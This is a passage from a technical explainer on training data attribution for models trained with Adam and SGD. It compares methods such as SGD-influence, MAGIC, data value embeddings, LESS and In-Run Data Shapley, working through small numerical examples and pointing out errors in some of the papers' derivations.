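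Another experiment, a longer run on handwritten digits, left out the training steps that changed the loss on held-out images least. The 60% of steps with the largest changes were enough to reproduce most of the model's predictions, but the shares no longer add up exactly when steps are left out.

### Why an exact share is not the effect of removal

The theorem describes one run, in which every example was present, whereas removing an example can also change the later gradients and the second moment. In the two-step run with $\theta^2$ as the prediction, the two measures give:

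| Example | Share of the prediction | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.606 | −0.816 |
| B | 0.249 | −0.293 |
| Sum | 0.856 | −1.109 |

Removing A lowers the prediction by more than A's share because the prediction is a square, so B's push raises it less when the parameter starts lower. The removal effects do not add up to the prediction because each example's effect depends partly on the other example, and the shares divide this joint effect between the two. When the measured quantity was the parameter itself, A's share of 0.75 was slightly larger than its removal effect of 0.725, so a share can overstate or understate the effect of removal.

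Eichin and colleagues describe their scores as "inherently statistical and not causal", but they tested how well the scores predict the effect of changing the training data. They retrained the digit classifier on 1,000 random subsets that kept between 50% and 99.9% of its 5,120 images. For each subset, they added up the scores of the remaining images. The correlation between these sums and the retrained models' predictions is called the linear datamodeling score. They also computed this correlation for TRAK, a widely used method that compares randomly projected gradients, and for TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*.

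On the digits, ExPLAIND performed about as well as TracIn, and TRAK did better than both except on the largest subset, with 99.9% of the images, where ExPLAIND scored highest. Eichin and colleagues call this setting leave-one-out, although 0.1% of 5,120 images is about five. Removing so few images should disturb the rest of the run least, which may explain the result, but one experiment is weak evidence for that. On the cat and dog images, where they tested only subsets with half the data, ExPLAIND scored 0.06 and the other two methods 0.05, out of a perfect score of 1, so none of the methods predicted retraining well there.

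The test is somewhat unfair to ExPLAIND, because the linear datamodeling score measures the effect of data on an average training run, while ExPLAIND's shares describe one specific run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats predicting one specific model as the harder problem. A method that could do this perfectly could also predict the average run by averaging its predictions over several random seeds, but a method that predicts the average perfectly might still fail on a particular model. The mismatch may account for some of ExPLAIND's low scores, but even if the test used a single run, an additive share would not be the effect of removing an example.

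The shares worked better when the intervention did not change training. Eichin and colleagues added them up for each parameter of the digit classifier and set the least important parameters to zero. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains the model, and its predictions were closer to the original's. Setting parameters to zero changes only the finished model, so the training history behind the shares still applies.

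From the shares, Eichin and colleagues hypothesized that the transformer's middle layers had learned a general way to represent the numbers, and that the outer layers later adjusted to it. The evidence for cause and effect came from a separate experiment, in which they copied the trained attention layer and the first linear layer into a new model with otherwise random parameters, then trained it. The new model learned to solve unseen problems within 200 steps, while the original had needed well over 1,000.

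### When only a few checkpoints remain

For most existing models, nobody saved the parameters at every step, and exact replay is impossible. A checkpoint may include $m$, but that buffer combines gradients from dozens of earlier batches. Recomputing those gradients would require the parameters from each of those steps.

Eichin and colleagues note that, in this situation, a single example's contribution through the first moment cannot be fully recovered. The geometric rescaling described earlier only estimates it. The combined effect of all the earlier batches is still available because the checkpoint contains $m$ as a whole. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, someone who has a checkpoint and the batch that followed it can divide 10% of the weight in the next update among individual examples. The other 90% comes from the saved buffer and is known only as a total.

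## Can the effects be computed by working backwards through the training run?

With a full record of a run, we can use the step matrices $J_s$ to carry the effect of removing an example forwards to the end of training, but each example needs its own forward simulation. In the earlier run of a million examples and 1,950 steps, about 975 steps remain after the average example, so simulating them all would take almost a billion products of a Hessian and a vector. Working backwards from the end of training takes only about 1,950 such products to compute every example's effect on a single test loss.

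### Carrying the test gradient backwards

Hara and colleagues introduced the backward calculation for SGD. Under their approximation, removing $z$ from step $t$ changes the test loss by about

$$\nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,g_{t,z} .$$

The product is the same whichever end the multiplication starts from. Starting on the right is a forward simulation of $z$. Starting on the left carries the test gradient back through the run:

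$$u_T = \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}}), \qquad u_t = u_{t+1} - \eta_t H_t\, u_{t+1} .$$

The estimated effect of an example in batch $t$ is then $\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,u_{t+1}\cdot g_{t,z}$. The vectors $u_t$ do not depend on which example we remove, so for each additional example we only need to compute its gradient and one dot product.

In the two-step SGD run, with the final parameter as the measured quantity, $u_2 = 1$ and $u_1 = 0.9$. The gradients of A and B are −10 and −3, so the estimated effects of removing them are −0.9 and −0.3. Both estimates are exact because the losses are quadratic.

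Hara and colleagues called the change in the parameters *SGD-influence*, and later papers also use the name for estimates of that change. Hara's software saves the batch, the learning rate and the parameters at every training step. It then computes $H_t u_{t+1}$ by differentiating the single number $u_{t+1}\cdot\nabla\ell$.

Each test loss has its own gradient, so it requires its own backward pass through the training run. The average loss over a whole test set needs only one pass, because its gradient is the average of the separate gradients. Hara and colleagues used this to look for training examples that raised the average loss on validation data.

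### One matrix for every test loss

To avoid a separate pass for each test loss, Wang and colleagues carry a matrix backwards instead of a vector. In the notation here,

$$W_T = I, \qquad W_t = W_{t+1}\,(I-\eta_t H_t) .$$

This summary matrix (unrelated to Sweeney's endpoint weight $W_r$) converts a small change in the parameters before step $t$ into the resulting change in the final parameters. Multiplying it by an example's initial push gives

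$$e_{t,z} = W_{t+1}\,\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,g_{t,z} ,$$

the estimated change in the final model if $z$ had been missing from step $t$. Wang and colleagues call this vector a data value embedding. Once it is on disk, scoring the example for any new test loss takes one dot product with the test gradient.

Updating a whole matrix with exact Hessians would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues use a form of the Gauss-Newton approximation, which builds the Hessian from the per-example gradients:

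$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t} g_{t,z}\,g_{t,z}^{\top} .$$

The recurrence then becomes

$$W_t = W_{t+1} - \sum_{z\in B_t} e_{t,z}\,g_{t,z}^{\top} .$$

It needs no second derivatives, because the embeddings from step $t$ supply the update that the earlier steps need. Multiplying $W_t$ by an earlier example's gradient subtracts each later embedding $e_{t,z}$ in proportion to the similarity of the two examples' gradients. This is how later texts on quantum computing reduce the influence of an earlier one.

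The approximation has a statistical justification for losses based on probabilities, such as the cross-entropy loss of most classifiers and language models. If the labels were random draws from the model's own predictions, the products of gradients would equal the Hessian on average. Real labels can be far from those predictions, which can make the approximation inaccurate. In the two-step run, B's gradient of −3 gives an estimated curvature of 9 instead of the true value of 1, and the estimated effect of removing A shrinks from −0.9 to −0.1. The approximate Hessian also never has negative curvature, so it cannot represent the directions in which training enlarges a small change.

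To save storage with large models, Wang and colleagues compress the gradients by random projection and treat each layer separately. They tested this on Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. With a projection dimension of 1,024, the embeddings took up 171 GB. The backward pass processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for a fast implementation of influence functions, which must recompute every training gradient on the final model.

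Wang and colleagues also used the embeddings to estimate when data matters most. After dividing each batch's influence by its learning rate, they found very high influence at the start of training, a long stretch of low influence, and a gradual rise towards the end. They then tried choosing batches by their similarity to validation data. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing it throughout, with less than a fifth of the computation. The influence estimates come from a formula for SGD, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for Adam, but the selection experiment is separate evidence for the timing.

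### Adding Adam's moments

Deng and colleagues extended the backward recurrence to AdamW. Under SGD, removing an example from a step is the same as shifting the parameters just after it. Under AdamW, it also changes $m$ and $v$, so a shift in the parameters alone would describe a different event. Deng and colleagues therefore change the gradient:

$$g_t(\epsilon) = g_t - \epsilon\,\frac{g_{t,z}}{|B_t|} .$$

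At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original run, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the example is missing. ($\epsilon$ here is unrelated to Adam's constant $\varepsilon$.) They differentiate at $\epsilon = 0$ and use the derivative as the estimate for full removal. The example's initial push then has three parts, one each for $\theta$, $m$ and $v$:

$$b_{t,z} = -\frac{1}{|B_t|}\,R_t\,g_{t,z}, \qquad R_t = \begin{pmatrix} \Gamma_t \\ (1-\beta_1)I \\ 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t \end{pmatrix} .$$

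$R_t$ is the same column that started the forward calculation. The summary matrix becomes three times as wide, and its recurrence uses AdamW's step matrix:

$$W_T = (I\;\;0\;\;0), \qquad W_t = W_{t+1}\,J_t, \qquad e_{t,z} = W_{t+1}\,b_{t,z} .$$

The three blocks of $W_t$ give the final model's response to a change in $\theta$, $m$ or $v$ before step $t$. At the end of training, the blocks for $m$ and $v$ are zero because no further step uses $m$ or $v$.

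In the two-step momentum run, which has no second moment, $W_2 = (1,\ 0)$ and $W_1 = (0.95,\ -0.05)$. Removing A raises $m$ by 5 and lowers the parameter by 0.5 at the first step, so the estimate is

$$0.95\times(-0.5) + (-0.05)\times 5 = -0.475 - 0.25 = -0.725 ,$$

which is the exact leave-one-out effect. The −0.25 is the part of A's push that was still in the momentum buffer after the first step.

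For a real network, Deng and colleagues separate the terms of $J_t$ that contain the Hessian from the rest, which we can call $F_t$. With the same Gauss-Newton approximation, the recurrence simplifies to

$$W_t = W_{t+1}F_t - \sum_{z\in B_t} e_{t,z}\,(g_{t,z}^{\top}\;\;0\;\;0) .$$

As under SGD, each example's estimated influence is also used to update the matrix. The term $W_{t+1}F_t$ accounts for the direct route and the sum for the indirect route.

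The paper's derivation has two errors that could mislead anyone implementing the method. The displayed equation for the push on $\theta$ omits the factors $(1-\beta_1)$ and $(1-\beta_2)$, which the pseudocode correctly includes. With Adam's default settings, the omission would make the part that acts through $m$ ten times too large and the part that acts through $v$ a thousand times too large. An intermediate line also multiplies the step matrices in the wrong order, although the final recurrence is right. The matrix for step $t$ belongs on the right of $W_{t+1}$, because step $t$ acts on the change before the later steps do.

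### Why Adam needs masking instead of projection

The backward pass goes through the run once, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. The obstacle is the number of parameters $p$. With a batch size of $b$ and no compression, the two methods need:

| | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Result for each example | $p$ numbers | $p$ numbers |
| Summary matrix | $p \times p$ | $p \times 3p$ |
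| Saved during training, per step | $bp + p$ | $bp + 3p$ |
| Computation, up to a constant | $Tbp^2$ | $3Tbp^2$ |

Tracking the two moments therefore triples the computation, but the dependence on $p^2$ matters far more. Deng and colleagues' smallest network, a digit classifier with about 13,000 parameters, would need a 2 GB summary matrix, at four bytes per number. A model with a billion parameters would need 12 billion GB.

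SGD-influence avoids this through random projection, which replaces a long vector with a much shorter one whose entries are random combinations of the original entries. The projection approximately preserves dot products between vectors, by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. With the Gauss-Newton approximation, the SGD recurrence uses gradients only in dot products and sums, so it can run on the short vectors.

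Working backwards with projected gradients fails under Adam, because Adam scales each parameter's gradient separately. Suppose a gradient has two entries and the projection keeps only their sum. The gradients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both project to 2. If Adam multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 10, the sums become 11 and 2, which can't be recovered from the projection alone. Scaling each gradient before projecting it would not solve the problem, since momentum carries the gradient into later steps that have different scales.

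Deng and colleagues' alternative is random masking, which keeps the same random subset of parameters for all steps and examples and runs the algorithm as if the model had no others. Each remaining number still corresponds to a single parameter, so Adam's scaling works as before. With $q$ parameters in the subset, the matrix shrinks to $q \times 3q$.

Masking leaves the direct route intact for the parameters in the subset, but it cuts the indirect route wherever that route passes through a parameter outside the subset. When the subset is small, the scores also vary with which parameters are chosen, so Deng and colleagues average over several masks. For Llama 3.2-1B they used ten masks with a dimension of 256, which cover a tiny fraction of the model's billion parameters. The method still ranked examples better than SGD-influence did in all their AdamW settings.

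### Differentiating through the whole run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom avoid both the Gauss-Newton approximation and the mask by returning to one test loss at a time. They give every training example a weight $w_z$ that multiplies its loss, with all weights equal to 1 in the original run. The derivative of the test loss with respect to these weights is the influence function of the actual training process. It predicts that removing a set $S$ of examples changes the test loss by

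$$-\sum_{z\in S}\frac{\partial \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial w_z} .$$

Batch order, initialization and all other randomness stay fixed, so this estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect when $S$ contains one example.

For Adam, the calculation carries a vector $\Delta_t$ with three numbers per parameter, the derivatives of the test loss with respect to $\theta_t$, $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$. In the notation here,

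$$\Delta_T = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla\ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}}) \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_t = J_t^{\top}\Delta_{t+1} ,$$

and the effect of removing $z$ from step $t$ is about $\Delta_{t+1}\cdot b_{t,z}$. This vector is the test gradient multiplied by the summary matrix. Fixing the test loss in advance therefore replaces a matrix of $3p^2$ numbers with a vector of $3p$, which leaves room for every parameter and the true Hessian. (The Adam formula printed in *MAGIC* has $m$ and $v$ in the wrong places, but the procedure works for any differentiable update.)

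The backward pass needs the optimizer states in reverse order. Saving all of them would take 23 TB for the run with a billion parameters and 1,950 steps. Directly applying automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing derivatives, would take even more because it stores the intermediate results within every step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this approach would take terabytes even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits.

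Their REPLAY algorithm saves memory by repeating parts of the training. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To work backwards through the last segment, it trains again from the start of that segment, divides it into $k$ smaller ones, and repeats this on the last of those until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those steps, deletes their states, and recomputes the ones before them. This takes on the order of $k\log_k T$ saved states and $1+\log_k T$ training runs. With $k = 13$, the run above would need about 40 states, or under 500 GB, and the equivalent of four training runs, plus the work of differentiating.

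Running the optimizer itself in reverse would need no saved states. Engstrom and colleagues rejected this approach because even plain SGD is not reversible in general, and rounding causes numerical problems where reversal is possible.

In practice, *MAGIC* takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each test loss. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, it took 15 minutes on one A100 processor. TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence-function method with an approximate Hessian, took 20 to 100 times as long for one test image. But their running time hardly grows with more test images, while that of *MAGIC* grows in proportion.

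Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same randomness. For ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected from a linear approximation. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test does not directly measure accuracy for a single example.

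The method also requires the outcome of training to vary smoothly with the weights, which it often doesn't in standard set-ups. Ilyas and Engstrom worked around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out all the data from those steps, where Wang and colleagues found the highest influence.

### Covering many test losses with fewer passes

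Each way of multiplying the step matrices covers a different part of the problem:

| Calculation | Training examples | Test losses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | One, or one weighted sum | All |
| Backward pass with a vector | All | One, or one weighted sum |
| Backward pass with a matrix | All | All, but only with heavy compression in large models |

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted sums of test gradients to reduce the computation needed for exact differentiation. The influences form a table with a row for each test loss and a column for each training example. *MAGIC* computes one row per backward pass. A pass that starts from a weighted sum of test gradients returns the sum of the corresponding rows with the same weights. Test losses that depend on the training data in similar ways have similar rows, so a few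 such sums may be enough to estimate the whole table.

The difficulty is separating the sums back into rows. Chen and colleagues approximate each row by the closest combination of the measured sums, which requires the dot product of every unknown row with every measured sum. They get these products from a forward simulation that changes each training example's weight in proportion to its entry in a measured sum and computes the resulting change in the final parameters. The dot product of that parameter change with a test gradient equals the dot product of the corresponding row with the measured sum. Each measurement therefore takes one backward and one forward pass through the training run.

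Chen and colleagues choose the weighted sums in two ways. MAGE is designed to recover the influence values themselves, so it gives more importance to test losses with large influences. SPELL gives every test loss equal importance, which suits predictions of how retrained models would rank. Each method outperformed the available alternatives at its intended task, on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

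### Examples seen in several epochs

Many models train on the same data for several epochs, or full passes, so removing an example means removing it from several steps. Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of each appearance separately and add up the estimates. *MAGIC* uses a single weight to control all of an example's appearances, so it also adds up the contributions from each step. The sum is the exact derivative with respect to that weight, but it may not accurately predict the effect of removing the example, because removal is a large change in the weight and the appearances can interact.

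Suppose a run consists of two SGD steps on example A alone, with the same loss $\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$ and step size $0.1$. The parameter moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.9. Without A it would stay at 0, so the true effect of removal is −1.9. The backward pass gives −0.9 for each appearance, or −1.8 in total. The difference arises because the backward pass shrinks the effect of the first removal by a tenth to account for A's curvature in the second step, even though removing A from the run would also remove that curvature.

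Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, correct for this by taking the example's own Hessian out of the batch Hessian whenever it reappears. For steps that contain $z$, the factor becomes

$$I - \eta_t H_t + \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,H_{t,z} ,$$

where $H_{t,z}$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z$ alone. In the example above the factor is $1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 1$, and the estimate is exactly −1.9. In a large batch the correction is small at each step, but it accumulates over the epochs.

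Shi and colleagues compared both estimates with actual retraining on datasets of 400 examples. For a small neural network that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, the correction reduced the typical error by 41%, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.401 to 0.406. The correction helped more in longer runs. The largest gains came after 38 epochs on newsgroup posts, where it reduced the error by 86% for logistic regression and by about half for a neural network.

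The correction gives each example its own sequence of matrices, so the examples can no longer share one backward pass, which was the main advantage of working backwards. Shi and colleagues instead carry a separate vector forwards for every example, which multiplies the number of Hessian products by the size of the training set. They suggest ways to reduce the computation, such as using only the last layer or only the early epochs.

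For Adam, a full correction would also need to include the quadratic part of the change in $v$, which is of the same order. Shi and colleagues added their correction to an existing Adam-based score in a four-epoch run on handwritten digits. The overlap between the estimated and true top 30% of examples rose from 0.18 to 0.21, where 1 means identical sets. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.18, so the original score was no better than chance and the corrected one only slightly better.

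## What do methods assume when they ignore or freeze the optimizer's memory?

An exact backward pass takes several times as much compute as training for every test loss, and an exact additive account needs the parameters from every step. Most attribution methods need far less because they leave out some or all of Adam's memory. The methods that need the least leave out both moments and score the examples as if SGD had trained the model.

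### Scores that treat the run as SGD

TracIn, from 2020, is the origin of many of these scores. Its ideal form adds up an example's one-step contributions under SGD. Since few people save every step, the practical version uses $C$ checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(\theta_k, z_{\text{test}})\cdot \nabla\ell(\theta_k, z) .$$

A positive score means the example helped lower the test loss. The formula uses the gradient of $z$ at every checkpoint, whether or not a nearby batch contained $z$, so each checkpoint represents all the steps around it. The formula includes neither $m$ nor $v$, so for a model trained with Adam, the score describes a hypothetical SGD run that passed through the same checkpoints.

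*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method, Hydra (2021). Hydra's fast version takes each training gradient from the step that used it and the test gradient from the final model. This is the same as setting every Hessian in the SGD formula to zero, which removes the indirect route.

In-Run Data Shapley reaches TracIn's ideal score from a different starting point, the Shapley value. Let $U(S)$ be the utility of a set of examples $S$, such as the fall in test loss it produces. With $N$ examples, the Shapley value of $z$ is

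$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{|S|=k-1\\ z\notin S}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big] ,$$

the average of what $z$ adds to sets of every size. No other rule has all of the following properties: an example that never changes the utility gets nothing, interchangeable examples get equal values, the values for a sum of utilities are the sums of the separate values, and all values together equal the total.

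Computing Shapley values by retraining on many subsets is infeasible for a large model. Wang and colleagues instead apply the Shapley rule to each step separately. Every step starts from the parameters of the actual run, so the effect of leaving out an example at one step doesn't carry over to the next. If the loss is roughly linear over one step, adding $z$ changes the test loss by the same amount whichever other examples are in the set. Its Shapley value is that change with the sign reversed, $\phi_{t,z} = \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, \tau_t\cdot g_{t,z}$, where $\tau_t = \nabla\ell(\theta_t, z_{\text{test}})$ is the test gradient.

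A more accurate version subtracts $\frac{\eta_t^2}{2|B_t|}\, g_{t,z}^{\top} H_t^{\text{test}} g_t$, where $H_t^{\text{test}}$ is the Hessian of the test loss. The subtraction lowers the value of an example whose gradient resembles those of the others in its batch, so near-copies share the credit. Under Adam, about nine tenths of the weight in $m$ comes from earlier batches, so near-copies in those batches should also lower an example's value, but the formula includes only the current batch.

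The method is fast because it never builds the per-example gradients. For a single input, a linear layer's gradient is $u_z a_z^{\top}$, the product of its output gradient and its input, so the dot product of two such gradients is

$$(u_z\cdot u_{\text{test}})\,(a_z\cdot a_{\text{test}}) ,$$

and ordinary training already computes all four vectors if the test example joins the batch. Wang and colleagues call this the ghost dot-product. When they trained a small GPT-2 language model on the Pile, the first-order scores added little to the training time, while the second-order version roughly doubled it. On GPT-2, the linear approximation misjudged the effect of an SGD step by less than 10%, and the second-order one by less than 4%.

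These error rates don't measure accuracy under Adam, for which Wang and colleagues use SGD as a proxy. The proxy can still be useful. They scored a sample of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, found negative second-order values for about 16% of the texts, and trained again without those texts. The new run reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. This shows that the removed texts were worse than average as a group, but not that each text's score was accurate.

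### Does momentum only rescale the learning rate?

A common defence of SGD-based scores is that momentum only multiplies the learning rate by a constant. The weights a gradient receives over many steps add up to 1 under Adam, or to 10 under SGD with a momentum coefficient of 0.9. Leaving out that constant would not change how the examples rank.

The additive account shows when this is true. Let $P_s$ stand for division by $\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\varepsilon$, and let $a_s = \tau_s\cdot P_s\, g_{t,z}$ measure how well the example's gradient aligns with the test gradient at step $s$. For small steps, and leaving out bias correction, the example's full credit through $m$ is

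$$\sum_{s=t}^{T-1} \eta_s\,(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,s-t}\, a_s ,$$

whereas the shortcut gives $\eta_t\, a_t$. The two agree if the learning rate and the alignment barely change over the next few dozen steps and the run still has that many steps left. For most of a long run with small steps, this is a reasonable approximation.

When the alignment changes steadily, the credit depends on the alignment about $\beta_1/(1-\beta_1)$ steps later, which is nine steps for $\beta_1 = 0.9$. If the alignment falls by 1% of its initial value per step, the shortcut overstates the credit by about 10%. The error is much larger if the alignment changes sign at every step, as it can when the parameters jump back and forth across a narrow valley in the loss. The contributions then nearly cancel, and the true credit is only $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of the shortcut's value, or about 5%.

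The approximation fails near the end of training even if the gradients are constant. It overstates the last batch's credit tenfold because that batch's endpoint weight is only 0.1. For a batch with 22 steps left, including its own, the error is only about 11%. This error doesn't change rankings within one batch, because all its examples have the same number of steps left, but it can distort comparisons between late and early batches.

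Even where the defence works, it applies only to additive shares, not to the effects of removing an example. In the earlier one-parameter model with a curvature of 1, the effect of a changed gradient on the parameter had reversed sign 47 steps later under momentum but not under SGD, and no constant factor can reproduce that reversal. The constant also matters in any formula that is not proportional to the learning rate, such as the second-order Shapley value.

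The argument does not extend to the second moment, which scales each parameter differently. Suppose a model has two parameters with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equal to 1 and 0.01, and the test gradient is $(1, 1)$. An example with gradient $(1, 0)$ scores 1 under SGD, and one with gradient $(0, 0.1)$ scores 0.1. Dividing the examples' gradients by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ changes the scores to 1 and 10, which reverses their order.

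### Rescaling by a frozen second moment

The simplest correction divides the training gradient by the root of a saved second moment:

$$\tau_t\cdot \frac{g_{t,z}}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} .$$

*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) lists TrackStar, a 2025 attribution method for language models, among the methods that correct influence scores for Adam's second moment. *OptiSelect*'s own AdamW scores use the formula above, with a small penalty for redundancy within the batch.

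The correction fixes the two-parameter example, but it assumes that the denominator would have been the same without the training example. At Adam's default settings this is often a good approximation for the current update, but the example's effect through $v$ can be large with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ or early in training. The formula also leaves out any effect on the length of later steps, so it would not count a rare large gradient's influence in shrinking thousands of later updates.

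Taking $\hat v$ from a single checkpoint also assumes that the relative scales of the parameters' gradients stayed the same throughout the run. If a parameter had large gradients early on and small ones later, the final $\hat v$ would give its early gradients far too much weight.

### Inserting an example into saved moments

LESS, a 2024 method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses both moments. It first trains the model briefly on part of the candidate data, a phase known as warmup, and saves a few checkpoints with their optimizer states. For each candidate $z$, it then calculates the update Adam would make from a saved state if $z$ were the entire next batch:

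$$\Gamma_t(z) = \frac{\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_{t,z}\big)\big/\big(1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}\big)}{\sqrt{\big(\beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_{t,z}^2\big)\big/\big(1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}\big)}+\varepsilon} .$$

*Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LESS as adding up cosine similarities between optimizer-adjusted gradients and the gradients of the target data. Cosine similarity compares the gradients' directions and ignores their lengths.

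The formula accounts for the candidate's effect on $v$, but it treats the candidate as the only example in the batch. In a real batch of 64, the candidate's gradient would have only 1/64 of the weight and would affect $v$ mostly through its products with the other examples' gradients.

The old momentum also becomes part of every candidate's score. Suppose one parameter has $m = 1$ and $v = 1$ well into training, and the earlier examples A and B have gradients 3 and −1. With Adam's default settings, $\Gamma$ is about 1.20 for A and 0.80 for B. Both values are positive even though A and B push the parameter in opposite directions. A batch with zero gradient would give 0.90. Subtracting this baseline from each score would show the candidate's own effect on the update, which is about +0.29 for A and −0.10 for B.

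If the score were a plain dot product, the shared momentum would add the same amount to every candidate's score at a checkpoint and leave their order unchanged. With cosine similarity, the momentum can change the order, because the score is divided by the length of $\Gamma$, which depends on how the candidate's gradient combines with the momentum.

The earlier two-step momentum run, in which the parameter ends at 0.925, shows how the shortcuts differ. Measured by how far each example moved the parameter, the methods give:

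| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD formula, as in TracIn | 1.000 | 0.350 | 1.350 |
| Example's own term in its own step | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| Whole update, including old momentum | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.925 |
| Additive account | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.925 |

The SGD formula credits both examples with their full effect on the parameter, although part of each effect had not yet reached it when training stopped. Counting only each example's own term leaves out the 0.25 that A contributed in the second step. Crediting the whole update gives the right total but assigns A's 0.25 to B.

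A score based on saved moments also depends on the training run that produced them. Yang and colleagues ran LESS with six different warmup datasets, keeping the candidate pool, target data and scoring rule the same. The top 500 candidates from any two warmups overlapped by between 7% and 67%, with a median of 42%. Models fine-tuned on the selected data scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark, compared with 62.3 after training on the whole pool. Changing the warmup data changes the parameters as well as $m$ and $v$, so the experiment does not show how much of the variation comes from the optimizer state.

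One alternative, TACS, scores candidates without using saved moments. It trains the model briefly on the target data and ranks each candidate by how much the model's loss on that candidate falls during this training, relative to its initial value. TACS was competitive with LESS in tests on instruction data and took 69% less processor time. However, it measures whether learning the target task helps the model on a candidate, not the candidate's effect in a training run.

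### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

Ding and colleagues set out to replace the SGD proxy in In-Run Data Shapley with a formula for Adam. Their fixed-state assumption keeps $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$ unchanged while the batch varies. Without it, the utility of a set at one step would depend on which examples took part in each earlier step.

Fixing the state creates a difficulty that SGD does not have. An empty batch produces no movement under SGD, but under Adam the old momentum still moves the parameters. Shapley values add up to the utility of the full batch minus the utility of the empty one, so they divide only the part of the step that the current batch adds. If the denominator is also fixed, the value works out as

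$$\phi_{t,z} \approx \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}\;\tau_t\cdot\frac{g_{t,z}}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} .$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and steady gradients, these values would add up to only about a tenth of the total fall in test loss, because each step's values leave out the movement due to momentum from earlier steps.

Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives a different formula. With the sign reversed so that positive values are helpful, and in the paper's notation without bias correction, it is

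$$\phi_z\big(U^{(t)}\big) = \eta_t\, \tau_t\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $z$, so the theorem, read literally, assigns the effect of the entire step to every example in the batch. The values for a batch of 16 would then sum to 16 times that effect. According to the proof, adding $z$ to any subset of the batch has this same effect, which cannot be true for a batch with more than one example.

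The appendix shows how a single example enters. There, Ding and colleagues define $g_t$ as the gradient of the example under study and insert it into the saved moments in place of the batch gradient, which is the same substitution as in LESS. They then expand the denominator around its previous value and keep only the terms without squares or higher powers of the example's gradient:

$$\phi_{t,z} \approx \eta_t\,\tau_t\cdot\frac{C_1\, m_{t-1}}{A_t} + \eta_t\,\tau_t\cdot\frac{C_2\, g_{t,z}}{A_t}, \qquad A_t = \sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon .$$

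$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the weights $\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_1$ with bias correction. The first term comes from the old momentum and is the same for every example in the batch. The second term is the frozen second-moment score multiplied by a constant.

Expanding the denominator doesn't change the final linear formula, because every term it adds contains the square or cube of the example's gradient. The added terms have this form because the derivation treats the example as a batch of one. In a real batch, the square of the average gradient also contains products of this example's gradient with the others. Those products are linear in $g_{t,z}$, so a linear formula could have included their effect on $v$.

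The momentum term doesn't affect rankings within a batch, but it can affect rankings over a whole run. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it has nine times the weight of the example's own gradient. Two identical examples at different steps could receive very different values because one followed a series of helpful batches.

The second term allows fast computation. Adam's scaling prevents the dot product from splitting into two small ones as under SGD, but software can scale the test gradient of a layer once, giving a matrix $\tilde G$, and then compute $u_z^{\top}\tilde G\, a_z$ for each example. Ding and colleagues call their method the Linearized Ghost Approximation. They measured its cost on GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, using batches of 16 texts on one A100:

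| Method | Texts per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW without attribution | 92.4 | 5.18 GB |
| Linearized ghost scores | 87.9 | 5.18 GB |
| Separate gradient and update for each example | 25.6 | 12.97 GB |

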